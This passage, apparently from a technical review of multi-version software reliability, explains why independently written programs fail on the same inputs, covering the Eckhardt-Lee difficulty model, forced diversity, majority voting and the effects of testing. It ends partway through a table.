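In Knight and Leveson's data, voting cut the average failure rate about 19-fold, far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. In the NASA data it cut the rate about 13-fold, but published figures for that gain vary widely. Bishop gives a 4-fold gain. Knight and Leveson's summary of the then unpublished data gives failure rates of 0.006 for single versions and 0.0002 with voting, a gain of about 30-fold. Cai and colleagues give 80- to 330-fold, but they start from a single-version failure rate of 0.069, about 13 times the rate in Walker and Caglayan's counts.

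They also overstate the gain in their own experiment, which they put at 900 to 20,000 times. They divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, and so assumed that a group of three would be 11 times more reliable than a pair. But each failing pair belongs to 32 of those groups, and all 32 would fail under majority voting. Correcting for this gives a gain of about 460 times over a single version.

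Individual groups of versions can also do much better or worse than the average. Bishop reports that in the NASA study, 60 to 80 percent of the groups of three masked every failure, depending on the operating conditions, while about a tenth cut the failure rate by 20 percent or less. A project that builds three versions gets only one group, which may be one of the poor ones.

### How much a handful of versions can show

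An experiment with few versions can easily miss dependence. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. Suppose a researcher picked six of their 27 versions at random and ran them on 1,000 of their inputs, roughly the scale of the six-language study. Six versions form 15 pairs, so the expected number of joint failures is about 0.2. At least four in five such studies would find none, even though the full experiment rejected independence by a hundred standard deviations.

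Running more inputs solves only part of this problem. It measures the six programs more precisely but gives little information about what six other teams would have written. Even in the larger experiments, the results depend heavily on a few programs. Without version 34, the Hong Kong study would have had no coincident failures, and its measured gain from voting would have been unlimited. In the NASA study, at least two of the three least reliable versions failed on 98 percent of the inputs that caused coincident failures. Twenty versions form 190 pairs, but each program appears in 19 of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

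A single pair of versions that fail together far more often than their individual failure rates predict is enough to reject independence, provided the researchers run enough inputs to rule out chance. A test with a million inputs can also detect a departure too small to matter in practice, so the size of the excess has to be judged separately from its statistical significance.

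## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

In the experiments, programs often failed on the same inputs even though their programmers had never spoken and, in many cases, had made different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and this alone is enough to make versions fail together, even when the teams work in complete isolation.

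Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Programming the right response to a landing in severe wind shear, where the wind changes abruptly, is harder than programming level flight in perfect conditions. Anyone who learned that one program had just failed would suspect difficult conditions and trust the second program less. Hughes reached a similar model for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's. If one of two identical cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

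### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programs that teams could write to a given specification, some more likely to be written than others. They treat writing a version as drawing one program at random from this population. Nobody could list the population in practice, but they use it to define precisely how hard a demand is. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on demand x. If a thousand teams wrote the program separately and about 50 of their versions failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.05.

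A finished program either fails on a given demand or does not, so its probability of failing there is 0 or 1. θ(x) can lie between 0 and 1 because it is the probability that a program a team has not yet written will fail on x.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the definition with an invented example of five possible demands and four possible programs, here called A to D.

| | Chance that a team writes it | Demand 1 | Demand 2 | Demand 3 | Demand 4 | Demand 5 |
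|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the demand | | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program A | 0.1 | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| Program B | 0.2 | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program C | 0.4 | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program D | 0.3 | works | works | works | works | fails |
| Difficulty, θ | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Programs A, B and C fail on demand 4, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. This difficulty depends on how the teams work as well as on the demand, because better training or a different test method would change the chance of each program being written.

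### Why the average pair is worse than independence predicts

In this model, two teams working without contact are two separate draws from the population. On a particular demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Because the draws are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². The versions therefore fail independently on any one known demand. Learning that the first has failed does not change the odds for the second, because we already knew how hard the demand was.

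In use, nobody knows which demand will come next. To find the chance that both versions fail on a random demand, we multiply each θ(x)² by Q(x), the probability of that demand in the demand profile, and add up the results. This gives the average of θ² over the demand profile, written E[θ²]:

joint pfd = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²]

By the same reasoning, the average pfd of a single version is E[θ]. The variance of a quantity, which measures how much it varies, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. For difficulty, that is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's main result:

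joint pfd = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two pfds, which would be the pair's pfd if the programs failed independently. The second term is the error in assuming independence. It is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same on every demand that can occur. The average pair therefore fails independently only if all demands are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

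Suppose that 99 percent of demands are easy, with θ = 0.0001, and 1 percent are hard, with θ = 0.1. Then:

average pfd of one version = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

joint pfd of two versions = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the unrounded average, 0.001099, or about 0.0000012. They fail together about 83 times as often as that, but the pair still fails about one-eleventh as often as a single version.

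The versions tend to fail together because their failures are concentrated on the hard demands. When the first version fails, there is a 91 percent chance that the demand was hard, and the second version fails on a tenth of hard demands. The second version's chance of failing therefore rises from 0.11 percent to about 9 percent. Hardware engineers use a similar proportion, the β-factor, for the chance that when one channel fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. Littlewood cites hardware data that put the β-factor between 0.07 and 0.4.

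How far the versions are from independence depends on how much the difficulty varies between demands, not on the size of θ. Eckhardt and Lee imagine two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally common condition. Each coin lands tails half the time, and both land tails 26 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if they were independent. If tails counts as failure, the coins fail very often but almost independently. The programs in the example fail only once in 900 demands, but their failures are far from independent because the difficulty varies by a factor of a thousand.

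Better programs are therefore not necessarily more independent. If better methods halved θ on every demand, the average pfd would halve and the joint pfd would fall to a quarter, but the pair would still fail 83 times as often as independence predicts. If they instead removed every failure on the easy demands and none on the hard ones, one version's pfd would fall from 0.0011 to 0.001, the pair's would hardly change, and the chance that the second version fails when the first does would rise from 9 to 10 percent. Engineers usually treat the β-factor as a constant, but Littlewood suggests that it could rise in the same way, because work on the separate channels may leave the common failures untouched.

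### When majority voting makes things worse

Because the versions fail independently on any fixed demand, the formula for 2-out-of-3 voting with independent versions, 3p² − 2p³, holds there with θ(x) in place of p. Averaging over demands gives:

voting pfd = E[3θ² − 2θ³]

In the example with easy and hard demands, this comes to 0.00028, or 280 failures per million demands. If the versions failed independently, there would be about four. A single version fails 1,099 times per million demands, so voting reduces failures roughly fourfold.

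The averages of θ² and θ³ are the rates at which two and three versions fail together, so anyone with enough versions can calculate them. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average pair failed together on about 13 cases per million and the average group of three on about 1.1. The formula gives 3 × 13 − 2 × 1.1, or about 37 per million, which matches the average failure rate they reported for voting groups. Both figures count the same failures, so the match does not support the model, but it does show how directly joint failures limit the benefit of voting.

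Voting does not help on every demand. Subtracting a single version's chance of failure from the voting system's gives:

3θ² − 2θ³ − θ = −θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)

If θ is the proportion of teams that get a given demand wrong, a three-version voting system fails less often than a single version when θ is below one half and more often when θ is above it. The voting system fails 35 percent of the time on a demand that 40 percent of teams get wrong, and 65 percent of the time on a demand that 60 percent get wrong. If most teams make a mistake, most groups of three will contain a majority that has made it, and that majority will outvote any correct version.

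The five-demand case shows that this can outweigh the benefit elsewhere. Demands 3 and 4 cause nearly all the failures, and both have a difficulty above one half. A single version has an average pfd of 0.0058, and the formula gives 0.0063 for three versions that vote, so voting makes the system slightly worse. A 1-out-of-2 system built from the same population has a pfd of 0.0037, which is better than one version but about 110 times what it would be if the versions failed independently. Because θ² is never larger than θ, adding a second version to form a 1-out-of-2 system cannot, on average, increase the pfd.

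For hardware parts that fail independently, majority voting helps whenever each part works more than half the time. Eckhardt and Lee show that a low average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is not enough for software. They prove that voting improves on a single version, on average, if no demand has a difficulty θ (the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it) above one half. Voting also improves on a single version if difficulties above one half are no more common than those the same distance below it. Demands with θ near 0.6, for example, are then no more common than those with θ near 0.4, and voting raises the probability of failure at 0.6 by exactly as much as it lowers it at 0.4.

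### What happens as versions are added

If a system needs only one correct version, each added version makes it more reliable until the only remaining failures are on demands that every program gets wrong. Its average pfd with n versions is E[θⁿ]. In the example with easy and hard demands, one version fails on 1,099 demands per million, two fail together on 100, three on 10 and four on one. Each extra version cuts failures by a factor of about ten, rather than the 900 or so that independence would predict, because nearly all joint failures occur on demands where a tenth of programs fail.

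With majority voting, the result depends on whether there are any demands on which most teams' programs fail. The table gives average failures per million demands. In its last column, the example also includes ten demands per million on which 60 percent of programs fail, for instance because the specification is misleading.

| Versions voting | If the versions failed independently | Easy and hard demands | The same, with ten misleading demands per million |
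|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,099 | 1,099 | 1,105 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 280 | 287 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 86 | 92 |
| 9 | less than 0.001 | 9 | 16 |
| 17 | less than 0.001 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| ever more | 0 | 0 | 10 |

As the number of versions grows, the share that fail on a demand settles close to θ for that demand. The majority therefore becomes almost certain to be right if θ is below one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is above. (If θ is exactly one half, the majority is equally likely to be right or wrong.) The system's pfd approaches the total probability of the demands that most programs get wrong. In the last column, the failure rate is lowest with 17 versions. Adding more versions raises it, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the demands where θ is above one half. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven versions were best, and another in which no number of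 versions could bring the failure rate below five per million.

Eckhardt and Lee also tried a pattern of difficulty that they considered realistic. About 99 percent of demands caused no program to fail, and each of the others caused between 1 and 10 percent of programs to fail, with the harder demands being rarer. The average probability of failure on demand was 0.0002. Using five versions reduced this about a hundredfold, whereas it would have fallen more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. A project would need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion demands, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so these numbers illustrate how large the error from assuming independence can be, but don't estimate it for any real program.

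An earlier model, which Avizienis coauthored, represented dependence with a single correlation factor. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number was enough, and their formulas support this. The failure rate of a pair depends only on the average of θ², but the failure rates of larger systems also depend on the averages of higher powers of θ. Two populations of programs can therefore produce pairs with the same failure rate but five-version systems with very different failure rates.

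### What makes a demand hard for every team

θ is only a proportion, and it can be high for reasons that have little to do with intellectual difficulty. The simplest is a mistake in the specification, which makes θ close to 1 on the demands it affects, so extra versions are useless there. An ambiguity has a milder effect, because some teams will guess correctly, and θ is then the proportion that guess wrong. In the early experiment on a reactor shutdown program, ten faults were common to two of the three versions. Bishop attributes such faults mainly to gaps and ambiguities in specifications.

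Other demands are hard because programmers share a misconception, like the forgotten 180-degree angle in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Brilliant and colleagues found that boundary cases can also make several teams' programs fail, even when the teams' mistakes are quite different. Bishop describes an example from the NASA sensor study, in which a mistake in the code that identified faulty sensors could make a program use too many sensors or too few, and either gave the wrong acceleration. Both kinds of mistake were likely to show up when a sensor's status changed, so the programs failed in bursts at the same moments. The model covers this case without modification because θ counts the programs that fail on a demand, whatever the cause.

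The least obvious cause is error masking, in which OR operations hide some mistakes, as they do in the launch interceptor problem. Bishop and Pullen identified it in the follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software. The specification explained most of the pairs of faults that coincided far more often than they would if they were independent. But in some groups of faults, every pair failed together more often than predicted, by almost the same factor, although the faults, their failure rates and the inputs they used had little in common. The faults in two of these groups affected the same one-bit output, which the programs calculated by combining several conditions with OR.

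Bishop compares the OR to a shutter, which hides a mistake in one condition unless all the other conditions are false. The program's inputs control the shutter, and both versions receive the same inputs, so it opens for both at once. Suppose that version 1 calculates a condition wrongly on a proportion a of demands, and version 2 does so on a proportion b. Suppose also that these internal mistakes are independent, and that the other conditions are all false on a proportion P0 of demands, which is roughly how often the correct output is 0. The outside world then sees the first version fail at a rate of a × P0 and the second at a rate of b × P0. Both fail at a rate of a × b × P0, because the shutter only has to open once. Dividing the joint rate by the product of the separate rates gives:

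(a × b × P0) / (a × P0 × b × P0) = 1 / P0

With a and b both 0.01 and P0 at 0.1, each version fails once in 1,000 demands and the two fail together once in 100,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. The ratio of these two joint failure rates is 1/P0 because a and b cancel, which explains why faults with very different failure rates produced the same level of dependence. It also means that reducing internal mistakes does not lower the ratio.

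The difficulty function θ is zero while the shutter is closed and above zero while it is open. This variation comes from the function the specification requires, and it would be there even if programmers' mistakes were completely unrelated. AND operations, choices between two program branches, and functions that select the largest or smallest of several values can hide mistakes in the same way. Bishop expects some masking in every program, since programs generally reduce many inputs to fewer outputs, but how much it matters depends on the problem.

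### What the model can tell us about an actual pair

Eckhardt and Lee showed that, on average, two versions fail together more often than independence predicts. The average is over all the pairs that teams could have written, and individual pairs can differ greatly from it. The five-demand case has few enough possibilities to list them all.

| The two programs | Chance of getting this pair | Joint pfd |
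|---|---|---|
| D with A, B or C | 0.42 | 0 |
| B or C with B or C | 0.36 | 0.0085 |
| A with B or C | 0.12 | 0.0045 |
| D with D | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| A with A | 0.01 | 0.0055 |

The average probability of failure on demand is 0.0037, but no pair has that value. Forty-two percent of projects would get two programs that never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Another 36 percent would get two programs that always fail together, so the second would add nothing.

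Eckhardt and Lee note that even if all demands were equally hard, two particular versions might have no failures in common, or many. They compare this to a coin that lands heads twice, which is not enough to call it biased. A single pair of programs that seldom fail together is therefore not evidence against the model, and the model is not a reason to doubt that pair's result.

A project also cannot use the formula to calculate the reliability of its system. Estimating θ(x) for a single demand would require running many separately written programs on it, and most projects have two or three. Knight and Leveson's data came closer than most. Eight of their 27 versions failed on the hardest of the million cases, which suggests a difficulty of about 0.3. But if 2 percent of all possible programs failed on some case, there would still be a better than even chance that none of the 27 did, so the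 data cannot distinguish such a case from one on which no program fails. Averages over many cases are easier to estimate. Squaring the average failure rate in that experiment predicts about 0.5 joint failures per million cases for a pair of versions, but the observed figure was 13, about 26 times higher.

Researchers have since looked for larger collections of programs. *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* (Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen) studies the function empirically. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analyzes 36,123 programs written to one specification. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) draws on a collection of more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems, which people around the world submitted to a programming competition website. Researchers can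 use collections this large to estimate θ for the contest problems, but they still cannot know it for a new flight control program, which has a different specification and different programmers.

The model shows that an average pair of versions fails together more often than independence implies, but it does not give the size of the difference for a real system. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot infer a pfd of one in a million for a pair from a pfd of 0.001 for each version, and have to measure the pair itself. They also point out that the model makes the favorable assumption that versions are drawn separately from a population, so no information about likely mistakes passes between the teams. Real projects may not achieve this, and even under this assumption the average pair does not fail independently.

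However, Eckhardt and Lee make the pessimistic assumption that both teams draw from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Teams that use different methods may find different inputs hard, and their versions could then, in principle, fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

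## Can deliberately different methods do better than independence?

Some projects not only keep their teams apart but also require them to use different languages, algorithms or tools, which engineers call forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover this case. They define a method as the whole set of constraints on how a team works, such as its language and its way of testing. Each method makes some programs more likely and others less likely or impossible, so each has its own difficulty function. θA(x) is the probability that a program written by method A fails on demand x, and θB(x) is the corresponding probability for method B.

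### How two methods can beat independence

The teams still work separately, so on a particular demand both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging this over the demand profile gives:

joint pfd = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The first term is what the pair's pfd would be if the versions failed independently. The second is the covariance of the two difficulties, which is positive if demands that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes Eckhardt and Lee's variance, which cannot be negative.

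Suppose that each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1 percent of demands and 0.0001 on the rest, and that the two sets of hard demands are completely separate. Then:

average pfd of one version = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001099

joint pfd = 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001² = 0.00000021

If the versions failed independently, they would fail together on 1.2 demands in a million, so this pair is about six times better than independence. It is also nearly 500 times better than two versions written by method A, which would fail together on 100 demands in a million.

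The result depends on the two methods having almost no hard demands in common. The table shows how the result changes if some demands are hard for both.

| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| 1 percent | 1.2 |
| 10 percent | 10 |
| 50 percent | 50 |
| All | 100 |

An overlap of 1 percent gives exactly the failure rate that independence predicts, because 1 percent of all demands are hard for B and that much overlap would occur by chance. To do better than independence, A's hard demands must be less likely than an ordinary demand to be hard for B. This is difficult to achieve, because landing in severe wind shear, for example, is probably harder to program than level flight in any language. A mixed pair can still be worth building if it does not beat independence. With a 10 percent overlap, it fails about eight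 times as often as independence predicts, but only a tenth as often as two versions from one method.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. If engineers could justify it, they could treat the independence figure as a safe upper limit on the pair's pfd. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment in which Knight and Ammann had planted errors. The second case was rather contrived, and the calculation needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, which no real project would have.

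### Programs and demands are interchangeable in the model

Littlewood and Miller also showed that the choice of a program and the choice of a demand play symmetric roles in the model. In the five-demand example, where each program has a row and each demand a column, the average of a column is the difficulty of that demand, and the average of a row is the pfd of that program. Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns two random programs that face one random demand. By symmetry, the same formula holds for one random program that faces two random demands, with the variance of the pfd in place of the variance of the difficulty.

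Programs A to D have probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005, which average 0.0058. If failures on two demands were independent, a program drawn at random would fail on both 34 times in a million. It actually fails on both 46 times in a million, because a program that has failed once is probably one of the worse ones.

The counterpart of forced diversity is running one program in two environments with different demand profiles. If programs that are unreliable in the first environment tend to be unreliable in the second, failure in one makes failure in the other more likely.

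### When mixing methods is the better choice

A manager who has two methods available could use method A for both versions, method B for both, or one of each. The square of θA − θB cannot be negative, so on every demand 2θAθB is at most θA² + θB². Averaging over demands gives:

joint pfd of a mixed pair ≤ (joint pfd of two A versions + joint pfd of two B versions) / 2

The right-hand side is the average pfd that would result if a manager with no reason to rank the two methods picked one at random and used it for both versions. For such a manager, using a different method for each version (forced diversity) gives an expected pfd no worse than using the same method for both (natural diversity), and possibly better (Salako, 2012, *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*).

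The indifference has to be between pairs of versions, not just between single versions. Suppose half of all demands are easier and half are harder. Method A's programs fail on 10 percent of the easier demands and 30 percent of the harder ones, while method B's fail on none of the easier ones and 40 percent of the harder ones. Both methods average a 20 percent failure rate. Two A versions fail together on 5 percent of demands, two B versions on 8 percent, and a mixed pair on 6 percent. Mixing is better than picking one method at random for both versions, which averages 6.5 percent, but a manager who knew these figures would use method A twice.

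A weaker method can also make the pair less reliable. Suppose that on the demands where A's programs fail a tenth of the time, B's fail a fifth of the time. The mixed pair then fails together on those demands twice as often as two A versions would. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that two methods that are each inferior to A can make a better pair than two A versions if they are different enough from each other.

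Littlewood and Miller proved that, for systems that need only one correct version out of n, the best design, other things being equal, uses every available method and divides the versions among them as evenly as possible. With five versions and methods A, B and C, two versions from A, two from B and one from C are better than three from A and one each from B and C.

No such rule holds for 2-out-of-3 voting. Suppose there are three small groups of demands, each making up 1 percent of the total. Each method produces programs that fail 90 percent of the time on two of the groups and never fail on the third, and each group is handled correctly by a different method. A single version from any method then fails on 1.8 percent of demands. Three versions from one method, voting, fail on 1.94 percent, and three versions from three different methods fail on 2.43 percent. With all three methods, a system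 that needed only one correct version would never fail in this example, but a voting system fails whenever two versions are wrong.

Littlewood and Miller describe a method as a sequence of decisions, and they show that different decisions are likely to lead to different failure behavior. Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, notes that Littlewood and Miller warned their assumptions might not hold in practice. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods. When engineers do, they usually know which mistakes a method makes likely, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Decisions also interact, so a manager choosing between two languages and two test methods may know how much the languages differ and how much the test methods differ, but cannot tell from this how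 much the four combinations differ.

### Does a different programming language change the hard demands?

In *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) studied about 16,000 first submissions in C, C++ and Pascal for three small mathematical problems on the UVa Online Judge, a website that automatically marks solutions to programming problems. For one problem, the program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The researchers ran each program on 2,500 or 3,240 inputs, which they treated as equally likely, and took the most common set of outputs as the correct one.

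They then removed the least reliable programs step by step, to simulate testing, and at each stage compared the average pfd of a single program with that of a pair. They kept the average reliability equal across the languages, so that the benefit of a more reliable language would not be mistaken for a benefit of diversity.

When the programs' average probability of failure on demand was above about 0.03, pairs failed almost independently and the choice of language made no difference. A likely reason is that about one in seven of the first submissions was completely wrong. A program that always fails adds the same amount to the difficulty of every demand, and versions fail independently when all demands are equally hard.

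Below a pfd of about 0.01, joint failures increasingly exceeded the rate that independence predicts, and the gain from a second program leveled off at a factor of between 10 and 100. In this pfd range, pairs of Pascal with C or C++ almost always did as well as or better than the other pairs. Pairs of C with C++, which are closely related languages, had no such advantage. For the problem that counts steps, van der Meulen and Revilla traced the advantage to faults in "for" loops, which were rare in Pascal. A C programmer has to write the loop's stopping condition and step, whereas a Pascal programmer gives only the first and last values.

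This fits what Brilliant, Knight and Leveson inferred from their own programs, that changing the language prevents coding slips but does little about misunderstandings of the problem. On the step-counting problem, the advantage of mixing languages had almost disappeared once the average probability of failure on demand was below 0.0001.

On another problem, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another, the advantage kept growing, and the reliability gain of the mixed pairs approached infinity. These pairs did better than independence because the last faulty Pascal programs failed on different inputs from the last faulty C and C++ programs. The result depends on only a handful of faulty programs. Only 71 people had submitted a Pascal solution, and in a pool with an average pfd below 0.0001, at least three-quarters of the programs never fail, since a program that fails on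 even one of 2,500 inputs has a pfd of at least 0.0004. Van der Meulen and Revilla suspected that their way of thinning the pools might have produced the effect, although they noted that ordinary debugging could leave a similarly small set of faults.

They concluded that mixing languages seemed to help but that three problems were too few to be sure. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, later tested several kinds of forced difference, alone and in combination, on a large population of programs. Some combinations reduced the pair's pfd much more than uncontrolled diversity did. The gains varied widely with the kind of difference and the problem, and the researchers found no simple rule such as "the more diversity the better."

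### Is complete separation the best arrangement?

Both models assume that the teams' work is completely separate, so that on any one demand the versions fail independently. Real teams receive the same corrections to the specification and often face the same acceptance tests. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call anything uncertain that affects both developments a common influence. Teams that learned from the same textbooks do not break the assumption, because their shared blind spots simply make some demands harder for everyone. An event that may or may not happen during the project, and affects both teams if it does, breaks it. The chance that both versions fail on a demand x then becomes:

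joint difficulty of x = θA(x) θB(x) + covariance of the two difficulties as the common influences vary

Suppose the specification is ambiguous about x. A team that has to guess gets x wrong half the time, and a team that receives a clarification gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. If the manager never clarifies anything, the two versions fail independently on x, and both fail with probability 0.25. Now suppose that in half of all projects somebody notices the ambiguity and the manager sends a clarification to both teams. Over all projects, each version then fails on x with probability 0.255, and both fail with probability 0.125. The versions no longer fail independently, since the product of the separate probabilities is only 0.065, but the clarifications have halved the probability that both fail.

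Salako and Strigini treat isolating the teams as a trade-off. Communication between teams can improve each version enough to outweigh the loss of diversity, and the best compromise may lie somewhere between complete isolation and a single version. They also warn that a clarification prompted by one team's question may pass that team's view of the problem on to the others.

Some influences make joint failures rarer by linking the teams' choices. Suppose there are two suitable algorithms, and programs using one fail on demand x 20 percent of the time while programs using the other never do. If each team picks an algorithm by tossing a coin, each version fails on x 10 percent of the time and both fail 1 percent of the time. If the manager instead requires the teams to choose different algorithms, the versions never fail on x together. The manager does not need to know which algorithm is weak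 on which demands. The chance of joint failure is the product of the two algorithms' difficulties under this rule, and the square of their average under coin tosses. By the same algebra as for mixing methods, the product is never larger than the square, so the rule does at least as well as the coin tosses on every demand.

### What testing does to diversity

Tests are the most common influence of this kind, because projects often run the same acceptance tests on every version. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) modeled this by treating both the program and the test suite as random draws. They assumed that the tester notices every failure and that the programmer then removes every fault that caused it.

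If each version is tested with its own independently drawn test suite, the versions still fail independently on any given demand x after testing. If both are tested with the same suite, the probability that both fail on x is higher by the variance, across suites, of the probability that a tested program fails on x. Suppose that 10 percent of untested programs fail on x and that half of all suites would expose the problem. With separate suites, each version fails on x 5 percent of the time and both fail 0.25 percent of the time. With a shared suite, each version still fails 5 percent of the time, but both fail 0.5 percent of the time, because a suite that misses the problem misses it in both versions.

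If tests are expensive to write and cheap to run, Popov and Littlewood recommend running both suites on both versions. Each version then faces its own tests and the other version's, so the pair cannot end up less reliable than with separate suites. If running tests is the main expense, giving each version a different suite makes more sense. When the versions come from different methods, the extra term introduced by a shared suite is a covariance and could be negative, so sharing a suite might produce a more reliable pair than using separate ones. Popov and Littlewood did not know what conditions would bring this about.

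Comparing the versions' outputs, known as back-to-back testing, misses any wrong answer that both versions give. Suppose each of two versions fails on 1,000 demands in a million, and they fail together on ten of those, always with identical outputs. Exhaustive back-to-back testing would remove the other 990 failures from each version, leaving both versions and the pair failing on the same ten demands. The pair's pfd would not change, but the pair, which was a hundred times more reliable than either version before testing, would be no more reliable than one of them afterwards. If the versions never gave the same wrong answer, back-to-back testing would work as well as checking against a list of correct answers.

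Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, approached the question through faults instead of demands. He imagined a pool of mistakes that programmers typically make, each with its own probability that a given team will make it. The shared fraction is the expected number of faults that two versions have in common, divided by the expected number in one version. Testing then removes faults from both versions:

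- If both teams' tests find faults in the same order, a fault removed from one version disappears from the other as well, and the shared fraction stays about the same.
- If the teams' tests are unrelated and each leaves a tenth of the faults, a common fault survives in both versions one time in a hundred, so a shared fraction of 10 percent falls to 1 percent.
- If both teams' tests find the unusual mistakes first, the faults that remain are the ones that many teams make, and the shared fraction rises.

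Knight and Leveson could not say whether shared faults are the ones that survive testing. Bishop's first look at their data suggested that the number of versions containing a fault had little to do with how often it caused failures. If so, tests that find the most frequent failures first would not change the fraction of faults that are shared. In the early reactor shutdown experiment, however, specification faults made up 12 of the original 104 faults but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Several teams are likely to make the mistakes that come from the specification, so testing probably did leave the versions in that project more alike.

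Bishop's model also offers an explanation for the leveling off in the contest programs. If β is the shared fraction and p is the pfd of each version, then:

joint pfd = βp + (1 − β)²p²

With β at 0.01 and p at 0.001, the pair is about 91 times more reliable than one version, compared with 1,000 times if the versions failed independently. However reliable the versions become, the gain cannot exceed 1/β, which is 100 here and close to the limit van der Meulen and Revilla observed in a later study. Only a smaller β would raise this limit, so Bishop favors giving the teams different test strategies. The formula assumes that faults present in only one version cause failures independently of the other version's faults. In the Knight and Leveson and NASA experiments, quite different mistakes often made two programs fail on the same inputs, so the real limit may be lower.

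## How much reliability does a second or third version buy?

Knight and Leveson published enough counts to calculate the average gain over every possible pair and every possible group of three of their versions.

### The gain in Knight and Leveson's data

The 27 versions failed 18,962 times, so the average version failed on 702 cases in a million. When k versions fail on the same case, they form k(k − 1)/2 failing pairs. Each of the 551 cases with two failures adds one pair, each of the 343 cases with three adds three, and so on up to the two cases with eight failures, which add 28 each. The total is 4,550 failing pairs. Twenty-seven versions form 351 pairs, so the average pair failed together on about 13 cases.

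If k of the 27 versions fail on a case, the number of voting groups of three that fail is:

k(k − 1)/2 × (27 − k) + k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6

The first term counts the groups with exactly two failing members, and the second counts those with three. Over the million cases, the two terms add up to 107,324 failures across 2,925 groups, an average of about 37 per group.

| System | Failures per million cases | Gain over one version | Gain if the versions failed independently |
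|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | | |
| 1-out-of-2 | 13 | 54-fold | 1,420-fold |
| 2-out-of-3 voting | 37 | 19-fold | 470-fold |

The last column assumes that all the versions are equally reliable. With each version's own failure rate, independence would give larger gains, about 1,930-fold and 640-fold, because the very unreliable version 22 cannot be paired with itself.

The rounded averages in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics imply a similar gain from voting, about 18-fold. According to van der Meulen, Knight and Leveson's separate 1986 paper on failure probabilities put the gain from three voting versions at 20- to 50-fold, so 19-fold is close to the bottom of that range.

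The versions varied widely around these averages. Version 22 alone caused half of all the failures, while the median version failed on only 97 cases. Eight of the 27 versions were more reliable alone than the average three-version voting group. Pairs also varied, but of the 162 that combined versions from the two universities, 126 never failed together. A version picked at random had a 22 percent chance of getting through the million cases without a failure, compared with 78 percent for one of these pairs picked at random and used as a 1-out-of-2 system.

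If the average pair of versions had halted whenever its two results differed, it would have given at most 13 undetected wrong answers in a million cases. But it would have halted about 1,380 times, roughly twice as often as a single version failed.

### Why the gain levels off as versions improve

Knight and Leveson's programs show the gain at one level of quality. In 2008, van der Meulen and Revilla returned to the programming contest website to see how the gain changes as programs get better. They analyzed the step-counting problem and then 60 others, using 89,402 programs in all. As in their study of languages, they removed the least reliable programs step by step and compared one program with a 1-out-of-2 pair at each stage.

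The next table compares their average gains, as van der Meulen reprints them in his thesis, with the gains expected if versions failed independently. The paper misprints the label of the least reliable range, which should presumably read 0.01 to 0.1.

| Average pfd of one program | Measured gain from a second program | Gain if the programs failed independently |
|---|---|---|
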